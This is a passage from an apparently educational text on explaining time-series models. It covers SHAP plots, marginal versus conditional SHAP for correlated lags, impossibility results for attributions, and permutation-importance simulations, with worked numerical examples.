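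Repeating DeepSHAP with the same background data reproduces its error, so repetition can't reveal it. A better check is to group the inputs into about ten blocks, compute the blocks' exact SHAP values, and compare these with DeepSHAP's values summed over each block. Ten blocks require only 1,024 values of v(S). Interactions within blocks can cause some difference, but a large difference is a warning that DeepSHAP may be inaccurate. Conditional SHAP is harder to check because the auditor rarely knows the true conditional distribution except in synthetic data. Chen, Covert and colleagues recommend that every SHAP analysis report the value function, the background data and the estimation method, and discuss convergence if the method uses sampling.

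### From a table of SHAP values to a summary plot

A SHAP value explains one prediction, so an auditor usually computes the values for many examples and plots them. Lundberg and colleagues introduced the two common plots, the summary plot and the dependence plot. Suppose a model predicts load, measured as its deviation from the average, from three inputs: the older value a, the recent value b, and w, which is 1 on working days and 0 at weekends. The model ignores a and outputs b at weekends and 2b on working days. With the six examples below as background data, the marginal SHAP values are as follows.

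| a | b | w | Output | SHAP of a | SHAP of b | SHAP of w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| −2 | −2 | 1 | −4 | 0 | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The average output is 0, so the SHAP values in each row add up to the output. In the last row, for example, knowing only b gives v = 1.5 × 2 = 3, because half of the background examples are working days, and knowing only w gives 0. So b contributes 3 if it is added first and 4 if it is added second, and its SHAP value is the average, 3.5.

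A summary plot has one row for each input and one dot for each example. The dots for b lie at −3.5, −2.5, 0, 0, 2.5 and 3.5. A dot to the right of zero means b raised the prediction above the average, and one to the left means b lowered it. Colour shows the input's value, usually red for high and blue for low. In b's row the red dots are on the right and the blue ones on the left, so high recent loads raise the forecast. The wide spread means b's contribution varies a lot between examples. In a's row, all six dots lie at zero.

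In the row for w, the dots lie between −0.5 and 0.5, with one red and one blue dot at each end. This pattern comes from an interaction between w and the recent load, though an auditor could mistake it for noise. A working day raises the forecast if the recent load was high and lowers it if the load was low.

Summary plots usually rank inputs by mean absolute SHAP value. Here b scores 12/6 = 2, w scores 2/6 = 0.33 and a scores 0. The mean signed value would be 0 for all three. Mean absolute SHAP values are in the units of the model's output, whereas permutation importance is in the units of the loss, and the two rankings can disagree. An input that shifts predictions up and down without making them more accurate can have a high mean absolute SHAP value and a permutation score near zero.

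### Reading a dependence plot

A dependence plot shows one input's values on the horizontal axis and its SHAP values on the vertical axis. Colour often shows a second input. For b, the points at −2 have SHAP values of −2.5 and −3.5, those at 0 have a SHAP value of 0, and those at 2 have SHAP values of 2.5 and 3.5. Colouring the points by w shows that they lie on two straight lines, with a slope of 1.25 for weekends and 1.75 for working days.

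For a linear model and marginal SHAP, the slope equals the coefficient. In this example, the slope differs from the model's response to b, which is 1 at weekends and 2 on working days. Shapley's rule splits the interaction between b and w equally between them, so the two lines lie closer together than they should. Lundberg and colleagues developed SHAP interaction values to separate a feature's own effect from its interactions. In the last row of the table, the 3.5 consists of 3 from b's own effect and 0.5 from its half of the interaction.

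Vertical spread at a single input value means that the input's contribution depends on something besides that value. With exact marginal SHAP, the spread comes from an interaction. With conditional SHAP, correlated inputs can also produce it, even if the model only adds its inputs together. Hertel and colleagues found a straight-line relationship between the previous week's load and its SHAP values, with higher SHAP values at night for the same load. They think this is probably because a load that is low for daytime can be unusually high for night.

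Neither plot shows how changing an input would affect the real outcome. In *Inside the black box*, Chung (2023) trained a GRU, a simplified relative of the LSTM, to predict US recessions from inputs that included the term spread, the gap between the yields on five-year and three-month government debt. In the dependence plot for forecasts a year ahead, the SHAP values changed sign at a standardised spread of about 0.2, and a larger spread lowered the predicted probability of recession. Chung notes that this agrees with the traditional interpretation of the term spread. The agreement suggests that the network learned the familiar pattern, but it doesn't show that a central bank could prevent a recession by widening the spread.

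The plots don't show accuracy either, because SHAP values add up to the prediction whether it is right or wrong. Chung also ranked the predictors by SHAP value for forecasts six months ahead, where the GRU recognised only 40 per cent of recession months and 32 per cent of its recession warnings were correct.

Each dot in the plot stands for a real example, but its SHAP value comes from running the model on mixtures of that example and background examples. Many of these mixtures may be off-distribution, which is easy to overlook because the plot doesn't show whether any of them could occur in real data.

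### Grouping and adding up over time

A window of 100 steps with 12 variables has 1,200 inputs, too many rows for a readable summary plot, so auditors group the inputs in one of several ways. Grouping by step gives 100 players, each containing all 12 variables at that step. Grouping by variable gives 12 players, each containing one variable's whole history. Dividing each variable's history into ten-step segments gives 120 players. The values in a group become known or unknown together, just as they move together when an auditor shuffles a whole block.

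Grouping also saves time. Hertel and colleagues combined a week of hourly loads into seven daily groups and treated each of the other variables as one group. On their synthetic data, this cut the time for one explanation of a transformer from 1,124 to 7.84 seconds. Other methods are specific to sequences. TimeSHAP scores variables and time steps by replacing values with their mean, and WindowSHAP scores windows of time. L-Shapley, which Chen, Covert and colleagues also describe, still scores inputs individually but considers only groups of their neighbours, which introduces some bias.

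The SHAP value of a group need not equal the sum of its members' SHAP values. Suppose an alarm goes off only if the load is high at two particular hours and the day is a holiday. With a baseline of two low loads and no holiday, each of the three inputs has a SHAP value of 1/3, so the two loads add up to 2/3. If the auditor treats the two loads as a single player, that player and the holiday each have a value of 1/2. Both results are correct Shapley values for different games, so the auditor has to specify whether the inputs were grouped before the calculation or their values were added up afterwards.

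If the auditor sums SHAP values across lags after computing them, positive and negative values can cancel. Consider a network that outputs b − a, the latest change in the series. At a = b = 2, the marginal SHAP value is 2 for b and −2 for a. Their sum, 0, correctly describes the two lags' combined effect on this prediction, but it doesn't mean that the network ignores them. Averaging the absolute values gives 2, but it also gives 2 for a network that outputs a + b, which predicts 4 at this point instead of 0. The average therefore doesn't show that raising the older value, a, lowers the forecast in the first network and raises it in the second.

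Autocorrelation makes this worse. If a and b are jointly normal with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the mean absolute SHAP values of the two lags in the b − a network add up to about 1.6, but the network's mean absolute output is only about 0.36. The sum therefore overstates the lags' joint effect by a factor of about 4.5. When a network responds to small changes in a smooth series, that series can look more important than another variable that changes the forecast more.

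Averaging over lags also hides when the model uses a variable. Chung's GRU took 25 predictors over 12 months, or 300 inputs. Chung scored each predictor by averaging its absolute SHAP values over all months and examples. A predictor with a mean absolute SHAP value of 1.2 in one month and 0 in the other eleven would score 0.1, the same as one with 0.1 in every month. To learn how far back inputs affect the network's output, an auditor needs the scores for each month, with their signs.

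## What mathematics shows about scores for dependent inputs

Marginal SHAP gives the older lag of Model A no credit, but it does so by running the model on combinations of the two lags that seldom occur. Conditional SHAP avoids those combinations, and this changes the scores even for a model as simple as Model A.

### Credit for a lag the model ignores

Model A outputs the recent lag b and ignores the older lag a. The lags are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and both equal 1 in the example to be explained. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) show in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that the value function of conditional SHAP, v(S), is simple when the model is linear. The auditor replaces each input outside S with its expected value given the inputs in S, then runs the model once. Here the expected value of b given a is 0.9a.

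With neither lag known, v is 0. Knowing only a raises v to 0.9, because 0.9 is then the best guess of b. Knowing only b raises v to 1, and adding a to b changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives

φ(a) = ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0 = 0.45

φ(b) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.55.

At other values of the lags, the SHAP values are 0.45a for a and b − 0.45a for b. In a dependence plot, the dots for a lie exactly on a line with a slope of 0.45, which an auditor could easily mistake for a learned dependency. In a summary plot, the mean absolute SHAP values are about 0.36 for a and 0.50 for b. On some examples the unused lag, a, gets a higher score than b. When a = 2 and b = 1, for instance, a gets 0.9 and b gets 0.1.

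In a longer window, most of the credit can go to lags that the model ignores. For example, suppose a model receives ten successive values of a series and outputs the latest one. Each value depends on the past only through the one before it, and the correlation is 0.9 between neighbours, 0.81 at two steps, and so on. If all ten values equal 1, v(S) depends only on the most recent lag in S. It is 1 if that lag is the latest in the window, 0.9 if it is one step older, and 0.81 if it is two steps older. As in the quiz game in the previous section, a group earns what its best member earns. The latest lag gets a SHAP value of 0.27, and the nine unused lags share the other 0.73.

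These numbers are exact values, not poor estimates. They show which lags carry information about the output, not which ones the model uses.

### Two models that agree on all real data

Suppose the two lags are exact duplicates, so a = b in every example. This can happen in hospital data if a dataset repeats a patient's last measurement until a new one arrives. Model C outputs 2b − a, which equals b when a = b, so it makes the same prediction as Model A on every real example. The table gives both models' scores for a and b, in that order, with the SHAP values taken at a = b = 1.

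| Score | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0 and 1 | −1 and 2 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Permutation importance | 0 and 2 | 2 and 8 |

The marginal SHAP values equal the models' coefficients at this point. Conditional SHAP splits the credit equally because each lag determines the other, so v reaches 1 as soon as either is known. The permutation scores follow from the formula for linear models, and they differ between the models because the coefficients differ.

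Marginal SHAP distinguishes the models by running them on inputs such as a = 0 and b = 1, where Model A outputs 1 and Model C outputs 2. No real example has these inputs, so the training data provide no basis for choosing between the models. Gradient descent trains a linear model by repeatedly adjusting each coefficient in the direction that lowers the error. The coefficients of duplicate inputs always receive identical adjustments, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. Marginal SHAP would describe the trained model accurately, but the split between the lags would depend on the random starting coefficients, and a second training run could reverse their ranking.

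Conditional SHAP depends only on behaviour that real data can test, but it credits a lag that Model A ignores and does not show that Model C responds to the same lag in the opposite direction. An auditor therefore has to choose between a score that depends on untested behaviour and a score that credits unused inputs. The choice matters in practice if a combination that never occurred before can occur later. For example, if a software fault sets the older reading to 0 while b is 1, Model A's prediction stays at 1 while Model C's jumps to 2, a difference that conditional SHAP does not reveal in advance.

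The problem remains when the lags are similar but not identical. At a correlation of 0.9, Models A and C make different predictions on real data, and marginal SHAP still gives (0, 1) and (−1, 2) at a = b = 1. Conditional SHAP gives (0.45, 0.55) for Model A and (0.35, 0.65) for Model C. It gives the older lag, a, positive credit in Model C, although raising a while holding b fixed lowers the prediction.

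Treating duplicate lags as a single player resolves the dilemma. The method then always changes both lags together, so it never runs the model on a pair with unequal values, and both versions of SHAP give the pair a value of 1 in both models. Aas and colleagues do something similar after calculating SHAP values, by sorting dependent inputs into clusters and adding up the values within each one. In either case, the auditor learns how much the model depends on the pair but not which of the two lags it uses.

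### The case for each version

Janzing and colleagues base their argument for marginal SHAP on the difference between seeing a value and setting it. An auditor who sees that a is 1 learns something about b, but overwriting a with 1 in the input file leaves b as it was. To find out what an input does to the output, the auditor should set the known inputs and let the others vary as they normally do. In the notation of the causal theorist Judea Pearl, this gives

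E[output | do(known inputs)] = the average of f over background values of the other inputs,

which is the marginal value function.

They support the argument with a case much like Model A. Two binary inputs are always equal, each equals 1 with probability 0.5, and the model outputs the first. Conditional SHAP gives the second input, which the model ignores, a value of 0.25 when both are 1 and −0.25 when both are 0. So a non-zero conditional SHAP value doesn't prove that the model uses an input, whereas an exact non-zero marginal SHAP value does, because an input that never changes f can't change the marginal v. I don't think the case for conditional SHAP has a good answer to this argument when the audit is meant to find which inputs a model uses.

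Aas and colleagues argue that v(S) should resemble the prediction for this example when only the inputs in S are known, and the conditional expectation is the best such guess under squared error. On this view, marginal SHAP is an approximation that assumes independent inputs, and it can be badly wrong when they are dependent. Aas and colleagues also endorse the dummy axiom because it would be "very odd" to give a non-zero value to a feature with no influence on the prediction. Yet their own value function gives the older lag in Model A a non-zero value, even though that lag has no influence on the prediction. This doesn't break the axiom, which only covers features that never change v, because knowing the older lag does change v.

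In its experiments, each group treated its own definition as the correct answer. Aas and colleagues simulated data with three and ten inputs and measured how far each method's output was from the exact conditional SHAP values. In a test with a linear model and three normal inputs, ordinary KernelSHAP did worse than all the alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues used linear models, some of them fitted to motion data from smartphones, and found that marginal SHAP came closer to the correct answer. They defined that answer as the coefficient times the input's deviation from its mean, which is the formula for marginal SHAP. These experiments show how well the software estimates each quantity, but they can't establish which one an auditor should want.

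The choice can reverse an explanation on real data. Aas and colleagues explained the predictions of a mortgage-default model with 28 variables, which they sorted into 12 groups. For one person, a group of variables raised the predicted probability of default the most according to their conditional method, but lowered it the most according to ordinary KernelSHAP. Aas and colleagues trust their own result because of the simulations, but acknowledge that the true values are unknown.

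Janzing and colleagues report that Sundararajan and Najmi, in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, had already noticed that conditional SHAP can credit an irrelevant input. Sundararajan and Najmi also objected that both versions of SHAP can credit two inputs differently even if the model treats them alike. Suppose a model adds two independent inputs, each either 1 or 2. The first is 2 with probability p, and the second with probability q. When both are 2, their SHAP values are 1 − p and 1 − q, which differ unless p = q. Janzing and colleagues reply that this is reasonable, because the rarer value is further from its mean and so contributes more to the prediction's deviation from the average.

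The same thing can happen with lags. In a stationary series every lag has the same mean, so in a linear model, lags with equal values and equal coefficients get equal marginal SHAP values. But load is lower on average at night, which is probably why Hertel and colleagues found higher SHAP values at night for the same load. An auditor who overlooks this could wrongly conclude that the model gives more weight to load at night.

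### DAG-faithfulness and its problems

A July 2026 preprint, *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, proposes a standard for judging attributions to lags. It represents a trained forecaster as a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a diagram of arrows with no loops. An arrow runs from an input to a forecast if the input still carries information about that forecast once all the other inputs and forecasts are known. The auditor then draws a second graph from the attributions, with an arrow wherever a score exceeds a threshold. An explanation is DAG-faithful if the two graphs imply the same conditional independences.

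The preprint derives two requirements from this standard. Two models that agree on all possible data must get the same scores, and an input must score zero if it adds no information about the output to what the other inputs provide. It tests them on three toy models of two lags, x₁ (older) and x₂ (recent):

- f₁ = βx₂, where x₂ = δx₁ plus noise;
- f₂ = βx₂ + γx₁, with the same data;
- f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁), where x₂ = δx₁ exactly.

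With β, γ and δ all equal to 1, f₃ is Model C. These are some of the preprint's results for the older lag.

| Method | f₁ (should be 0) | f₂ (should be above 0) | f₃ (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
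| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

FIT and WinIT replace a removed value with one that is likely under a generative model, and Dynamask replaces it with a smoothed version of the series. These methods avoid false credit in f₁ and f₃, but FIT and WinIT also give no credit to the older lag in f₂, which the model does use. In the preprint, a score of 0.01 counts as an error for TS-MULE in f₁ and as a success for Dynamask in f₂. This is consistent with a threshold of exactly zero, but at that threshold a little sampling noise could reverse either verdict.

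The results contradict a claim in the preprint's own proof sketch that both marginal and conditional SHAP credit an older lag that is related to the output only through a more recent one. In Model A, which has this structure, conditional SHAP does credit the older lag, with a score of 0.45. But marginal SHAP must give it zero under the dummy axiom, because changing the older lag never changes the output and so never changes v. KernelSHAP's score of 0.00 for f₁ is consistent with this.

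The mistake seems to come from the word "marginal". The preprint's appendix analyses the average size of the change in expected output when only the older lag is known, which is about 0.72 for Model A. This score conditions on the older lag, so it belongs with conditional SHAP, where it corresponds to the step from v(no inputs) to v(a). The preprint then extends its conclusion to every method whose score is at least some fixed positive multiple of this one, including SHAP. But marginal SHAP gives the lag 0, which is less than any positive multiple of 0.72.

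Even in a corrected version of the argument, each method violates one requirement. Conditional SHAP can give nonzero scores to lags that add no information, and marginal SHAP can give different scores to models that agree on all possible data. But marginal SHAP fails only because some combinations of lags are impossible in f₃. With even a tiny amount of noise in the lags, every combination becomes possible, so two continuous models that agree on all possible data are the same function, and marginal SHAP meets both requirements. In practice, problems arise even when every combination is possible, if some are so rare that the training data barely constrain the model there. DAG-faithfulness doesn't distinguish that situation from one with plenty of data.

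The preprint's definition also gives strange results for duplicate lags. If x₂ = δx₁ exactly, each lag can be calculated from the other, so neither adds information once the other is known. By this definition, neither lag should have an arrow to the forecast, even though the forecast depends only on these two lags. The preprint nevertheless includes an arrow from the recent lag.

Forecasting several steps ahead causes a similar difficulty. Suppose a network forecasts the next hour's load as b and the following hour's as 0.9b. Either forecast is enough to calculate b, so b adds nothing once the other forecast is known, and the definition removes both arrows. SHAP avoids this by explaining each forecast hour separately. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, prove that any rule satisfying the Shapley axioms for a model with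 several outputs must explain each output separately.

The preprint states that it has no general method that meets its standard. For real data, it suggests changing an input that has no arrow, holding the rest of the window fixed, and checking that the forecast stays the same. This is a good test of whether a model uses an input, but Model C would fail it because changing the older lag alone changes the output, even though that lag has no arrow under the preprint's definition.

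### An impossibility theorem for small changes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two inferences auditors often draw from SHAP values can be no better than guessing, whether or not the inputs are correlated. One is that a positive value means raising the input would raise the output. The other is that a value near zero means the output is insensitive to the input.

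In their set-up, an auditor has the SHAP value of one input on one example. The auditor has to decide between two hypotheses about how the output responds when that input moves within a small range around its current value, for example that it rises or that it falls. Sensitivity is the chance of accepting the second hypothesis when it is true, and specificity is the chance of keeping the first when that one is true. Both refer to the worst case over all models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem states that for every decision rule based on the attributions,

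specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss, with 0.5 for both, already reaches this limit.

The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average output. Linear means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. Marginal SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients under mild conditions. The theorem also requires the input to be continuous and some background data to lie outside the small range. The model class must include functions that follow either hypothesis inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it, which is usually true of neural networks of moderate size.

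A model with a single input x illustrates the proof. Suppose half of the background examples have x = 0 and half have x = 1, and the auditor wants to explain the output at x = 1. Model P outputs x. Model Q rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls linearly through 1 at x = 1. Both models output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so both have an average output of 0.5 and a SHAP value of 0.5. Yet a small increase from x = 1 raises the output of P and lowers that of Q. Two models can also respond identically to small changes around x = 1 but have different SHAP values there. For example, a model that matches P above x = 0.8 but outputs −3 at x = 0 has a SHAP value of 2. A model's behaviour far from the example can shift its average output, and therefore the SHAP value, by any amount.

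Bilodeau and colleagues prove the theorem for marginal SHAP. They expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but leave it to future work. Conditional SHAP needs a different proof because it is not linear in their sense. In Model A, for example, it gives the older lag credit that comes from the function of b. Switching to conditional SHAP doesn't solve this problem, though, because with only one input there is nothing to condition on, so both P and Q still get 0.5. The theorem doesn't cover permutation importance, which does not divide up a single prediction.

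A worst-case theorem does not show whether trained networks often behave like Q, but two further results from Bilodeau and colleagues bear on this. They show that for functions of the form cxⁿ − x, with c drawn from a normal distribution, the SHAP value at x = 1 has the wrong sign for between 25 and 50 per cent of the functions under certain background data. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved each input by up to 10 per cent of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the direction and size of the response. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all tests. Simpler methods, such as the gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on the images.

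These tests are a little unfair to SHAP, which compares an example with the whole background and was not designed to describe small changes. But auditors do read SHAP values as describing small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. They also cite Kumar and colleagues, who calculated exact SHAP values for simple functions and got counterintuitive results.

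None of the eight datasets was a time series or text. The theorem still applies to a network that forecasts from hourly loads, because loads are continuous and such networks are flexible enough. Language is harder to fit because moving a word slightly up or down has no obvious meaning, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect the result to hold for discrete inputs that can take more than a few values.

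Several options remain open to an auditor. If the model is linear, marginal SHAP reveals its coefficients as long as the input differs from its mean. For extremely small changes, the gradient is reliable. For somewhat larger ones, the auditor can simply change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if the output can't change faster than some rate L. To find out whether moving one input by up to δ changes the output by at least ε, the auditor tries n random values in that range. This never produces a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

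1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a detection rate of about 92 per cent. If the output can change ten times as fast (L = 10), the same effect could be confined to a much narrower range of input values, and reaching a rate of 90 per cent takes about 57 runs. Testing each of 168 lags separately is feasible, although the auditor has to assume a value for L. Testing all joint changes is not feasible because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for only ten inputs. Changing one lag at a time would also miss a dependency that appears only when several lags change together.

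### Why a correct score can mislead about the world

Even a score that correctly describes an accurate model can suggest a false relation in the world. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate this with a test for diabetes. A patient has eaten breakfast before the test, against the doctor's instructions. The measured glucose level is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U,

where C is the carbohydrate intake at breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. The intake averages 60, and 15 per cent of patients have diabetes. In this example, breakfast has no effect on whether someone has diabetes.

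Yet an accurate model should lower its predicted risk when the intake is high. If the glucose level is 129, the probability of diabetes by Bayes' rule is about 91 per cent for an intake of 35, 15 per cent for 60, and 0.3 per cent for 85. A large breakfast explains the high reading, so there is less reason to suspect diabetes. This is an example of collider bias, in which two independent causes become associated once their common effect is known. In the summary plot, high intakes have negative SHAP values, which a careless reader might take to mean that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

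Martin and Haufe computed these values with conditional expectations, but marginal SHAP would show the same pattern, because the model's prediction falls as intake rises at any fixed glucose level. Readers can't tell from the data alone whether a negative score reflects a protective effect or collider bias. They also need to know that breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose.

The proposed remedy, causal context Shapley or cc-Shapley, builds this knowledge into the calculation. It measures the importance of C in the context of G as

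E[Y | C, do(G)] − E[Y | do(G)],

where do(G) means that someone sets the glucose level by intervention instead of observing it. A level set in this way carries no information about diabetes, so there is nothing for breakfast to explain, and C gets a score of zero. The calculation requires a causal diagram of the inputs and the target, which an auditor may not have. Martin and Haufe note that Janzing, Frye, Heskes and their colleagues had already proposed other Shapley values with causal ingredients. They designed theirs specifically to remove collider bias while still scoring inputs in combination, because scoring each input alone can miss interactions.

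In forecasting, the target can't cause its own earlier values, but an unobserved variable that affects both can produce the same pattern. Suppose a network forecasts tomorrow's electricity load from yesterday's load and a record of one-off events. If a televised football final raised yesterday's load, underlying demand was probably lower than that load, so the network should forecast less than it would from yesterday's load alone. The event then gets a negative SHAP value, although football finals don't reduce demand on later days.

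A negative score of this kind still describes a real learned dependency. Martin and Haufe argue that this ambiguity also makes ordinary Shapley values unsuitable for checking models, but that depends on what the auditor is checking. In the diabetes example, cc-Shapley scores breakfast at zero, yet changing the recorded breakfast from 35 to 85 lowers an accurate model's prediction from 91 per cent to 0.3 per cent.

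## Simulations with correlated inputs and a known answer

Examples such as Model A have coefficients chosen in advance, but a trained model learns its behaviour from data. Where the data are sparse, its predictions depend on the learning method. To see how this affects the scores, researchers generate data from a known formula, train several kinds of model on it and compare each model's scores with the formula.

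### Ten inputs with known coefficients

The best-known simulation of this kind comes from Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, the first version of the article by Hooker, Mentch and Zhou. Their target is

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Each input is uniform between 0 and 1. The inputs are independent of one another, except that x₁ and x₂ have a correlation parameter of either 0 or 0.9. Since x₁ and x₂ have the same coefficient as x₃, x₄ and x₅, all five should come out as equally important.

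Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear model on 2,000 examples. They computed permutation importance on the training data and averaged the inputs' ranks over repeated simulations. When the inputs were independent, permutation importance ranked them in the order of their coefficients for all three models. With a correlation of 0.9, it ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅ for the forest and the network, and often above x₉, which has a larger coefficient. The linear model's ranking did not change.

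In another experiment, x₁ and x₂ had coefficients of 0.8, the same as x₈, so their average rank should have been 4, counting up from the least important input. In small samples, any correlation tended to push them above x₃, x₄ and x₅. Larger samples removed this error when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong, the average rank fell as the sample grew from 100 to 5,000 examples and never dropped below 5. In the peer-reviewed 2021 version, Hooker and colleagues examine a range of model set-ups and also conclude that shuffling can greatly exaggerate the importance of correlated inputs.

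### How shuffling forces a model to extrapolate

Hooker and Mentch explain the error with a smaller simulation, in which y equals x₁ plus a little noise and x₂ has no effect. The two inputs again have a correlation parameter of 0.9, so the 200 training examples lie in a band along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Shuffling x₂ scatters the examples over the whole unit square, including two corners that contain no training data.

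An example at (0.1, 0.1) has a y of about 0.1. If shuffling replaces its x₂ with 0.9, the forest must predict y at (0.1, 0.9). Each tree divides the square into rectangles and predicts the average target of the training examples in the rectangle that contains the point. There are no training examples near (0.1, 0.9), so its rectangle must stretch as far as the band. If it stretches down, it reaches examples near (0.1, 0.1), and the tree predicts about 0.1. If it stretches right, it reaches examples near (0.9, 0.9), and the tree predicts about 0.9.

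Rectangles of the second kind occur because the trees split on x₂ as well as x₁. A random forest considers only a random subset of inputs at each split, and x₂ is a good substitute when x₁ is not in the subset. If 30 per cent of the trees predict 0.9 and the rest predict 0.1, the forest's output is 0.34, while the correct value is still 0.1. The extra error adds to the permutation importance of x₂.

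Neural networks go wrong in a different way. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on such data and found that their predictions varied much more in the empty corners than inside the band. Because squared error penalises deviations in either direction, this variation can make x₂ look important even if the networks are right on average. If a network's outputs at the shuffled points are off by a random amount with mean 0 and variance v, the score of x₂ rises by v.

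The linear model also has to extrapolate, but it has only one coefficient per input. The examples in the band are enough to establish that its coefficient for x₂ is close to 0, and the model applies the same coefficient in the corners. It gets the corners right because the true relationship is linear there too. If the relationship were curved, a linear model could be wrong both inside and outside the band.

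In the ten-input simulation, the high score for x₁ and x₂ comes partly from extrapolation and partly from how the forest actually uses the pair. Both inputs affect the target, and because they rise and fall together, a forest can easily detect their joint effect. Hooker and Mentch argue that the trees therefore split on this pair more often and capture its effect more fully near the edges of the range.

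The simulations treat the formula that generated the data as the correct answer, but an auditor wants to describe the fitted model. In the two-input example, the forest does use x₂, although much of x₂'s score comes from the empty corners of the input space. The mechanism requires only dependent inputs and a flexible model, so it is not limited to tabular data. A network that forecasts from neighbouring lags meets both conditions.

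### How often an irrelevant input looks significant

Auditors sometimes turn a score into a significance test. At the usual 5 per cent level, the test should find an irrelevant input significant in only 5 per cent of datasets. Mandel and Barnett (2023), in *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*, measured how far correlation raises this rate for their own test. They generated 500 examples with eight inputs, whose correlations came from questionnaires about concussion. Seven of the inputs affected the target, and they tested the eighth. The false-positive rates over 300 simulations per setting were as follows.

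| Correlation among the inputs | Average strength | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.05 |
| Low | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| High | 0.60 | 0.32 |

The test is related to permutation importance. It trains a network and averages the squared gradient over the examples to measure how steeply the output changes with the input. It then shuffles the input, trains a new network on the altered data and measures the gradient again, repeating this 500 times. The p-value is the share of these new networks with a larger average than the original.

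The test retrains the network after each shuffle, so it does not evaluate a fixed network on off-distribution inputs. Mandel and Barnett attribute the false positives to the loss of correlation between the shuffled input and the others. The effects of correlated inputs are hard to separate, which is probably why the original network may give an irrelevant input a sizeable weight by chance. In a linear regression on two inputs with a correlation of 0.9, the variance of each estimated coefficient is 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, times what it would be with independent inputs. Shuffling removes the correlation, so the retrained networks lack this extra variance and the original network's gradient looks unusually large in comparison.

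Ordinary permutation importance has a similar problem. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023) give a formula for it in the linear case in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*. For example, suppose a and b are the two lags from Model A, with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The target is b plus noise, but a model fitted to a limited sample outputs 0.1a + 0.91b. The errors in the two weights nearly cancel because a is usually close to b, so they add only 0.0019 to the mean squared error on new data. Shuffling a stops them from cancelling and raises this part of the error to 0.0181, so the score of a is the difference, 0.0162. More test data would not bring the score down to 0, because the fitted weights stay the same. If a and b were independent, the errors would not cancel even before shuffling, and the expected score would be 0.

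Whether this is a false positive depends on the question. Lag a adds no information about the target once b is known, so this result would mislead a scientist looking for useful predictors. But the fitted model gives a weight of 0.1 to a, which an auditor checking which inputs the model uses would want to know.

### Shuffling only the unpredictable part

Conditional permutation keeps the shuffled input consistent with the other inputs. Strobl and colleagues proposed a version for random forests in 2008, and Chamma and colleagues developed one for any model. In the any-model version, the auditor trains a second model to predict input j from all the other inputs, then subtracts each prediction from the actual value to get a remainder. The auditor shuffles only the remainders across examples, adds them back to the predictions and measures the rise in the original model's error.

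Model A outputs b. The best prediction of b from a is 0.9a, which leaves a remainder with a variance of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Conditional permutation replaces b with 0.9a plus the remainder from another example. The old and new values differ only in their remainders, so their difference has a variance of 2 × 0.19 = 0.38. If the target is b plus noise, the score of b is 0.38, compared with 2 under ordinary permutation. The score of a stays at 0 because Model A ignores a.

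Model A still depends entirely on b, but the score is lower because conditional permutation scrambles only the part of b that cannot be predicted from a, whereas ordinary permutation gives b a value unrelated to a. The resulting loss of accuracy is close to a measure of the information b adds beyond a. A regulator may instead want to know whether the model uses b at all.

The difference is clearer with the network that outputs the average of a and b. The table gives the scores of a and b, in that order, when the target is b plus noise. The last row assumes that the refitted model makes the best possible prediction from the remaining lag.

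| Method | Model A | Network that averages a and b |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation | 0 and 2 | 0.45 and 0.55 |
| Conditional permutation | 0 and 0.38 | 0 and 0.19 |
| Removal and refitting | 0 and 0.19 | −0.05 and 0.14 |

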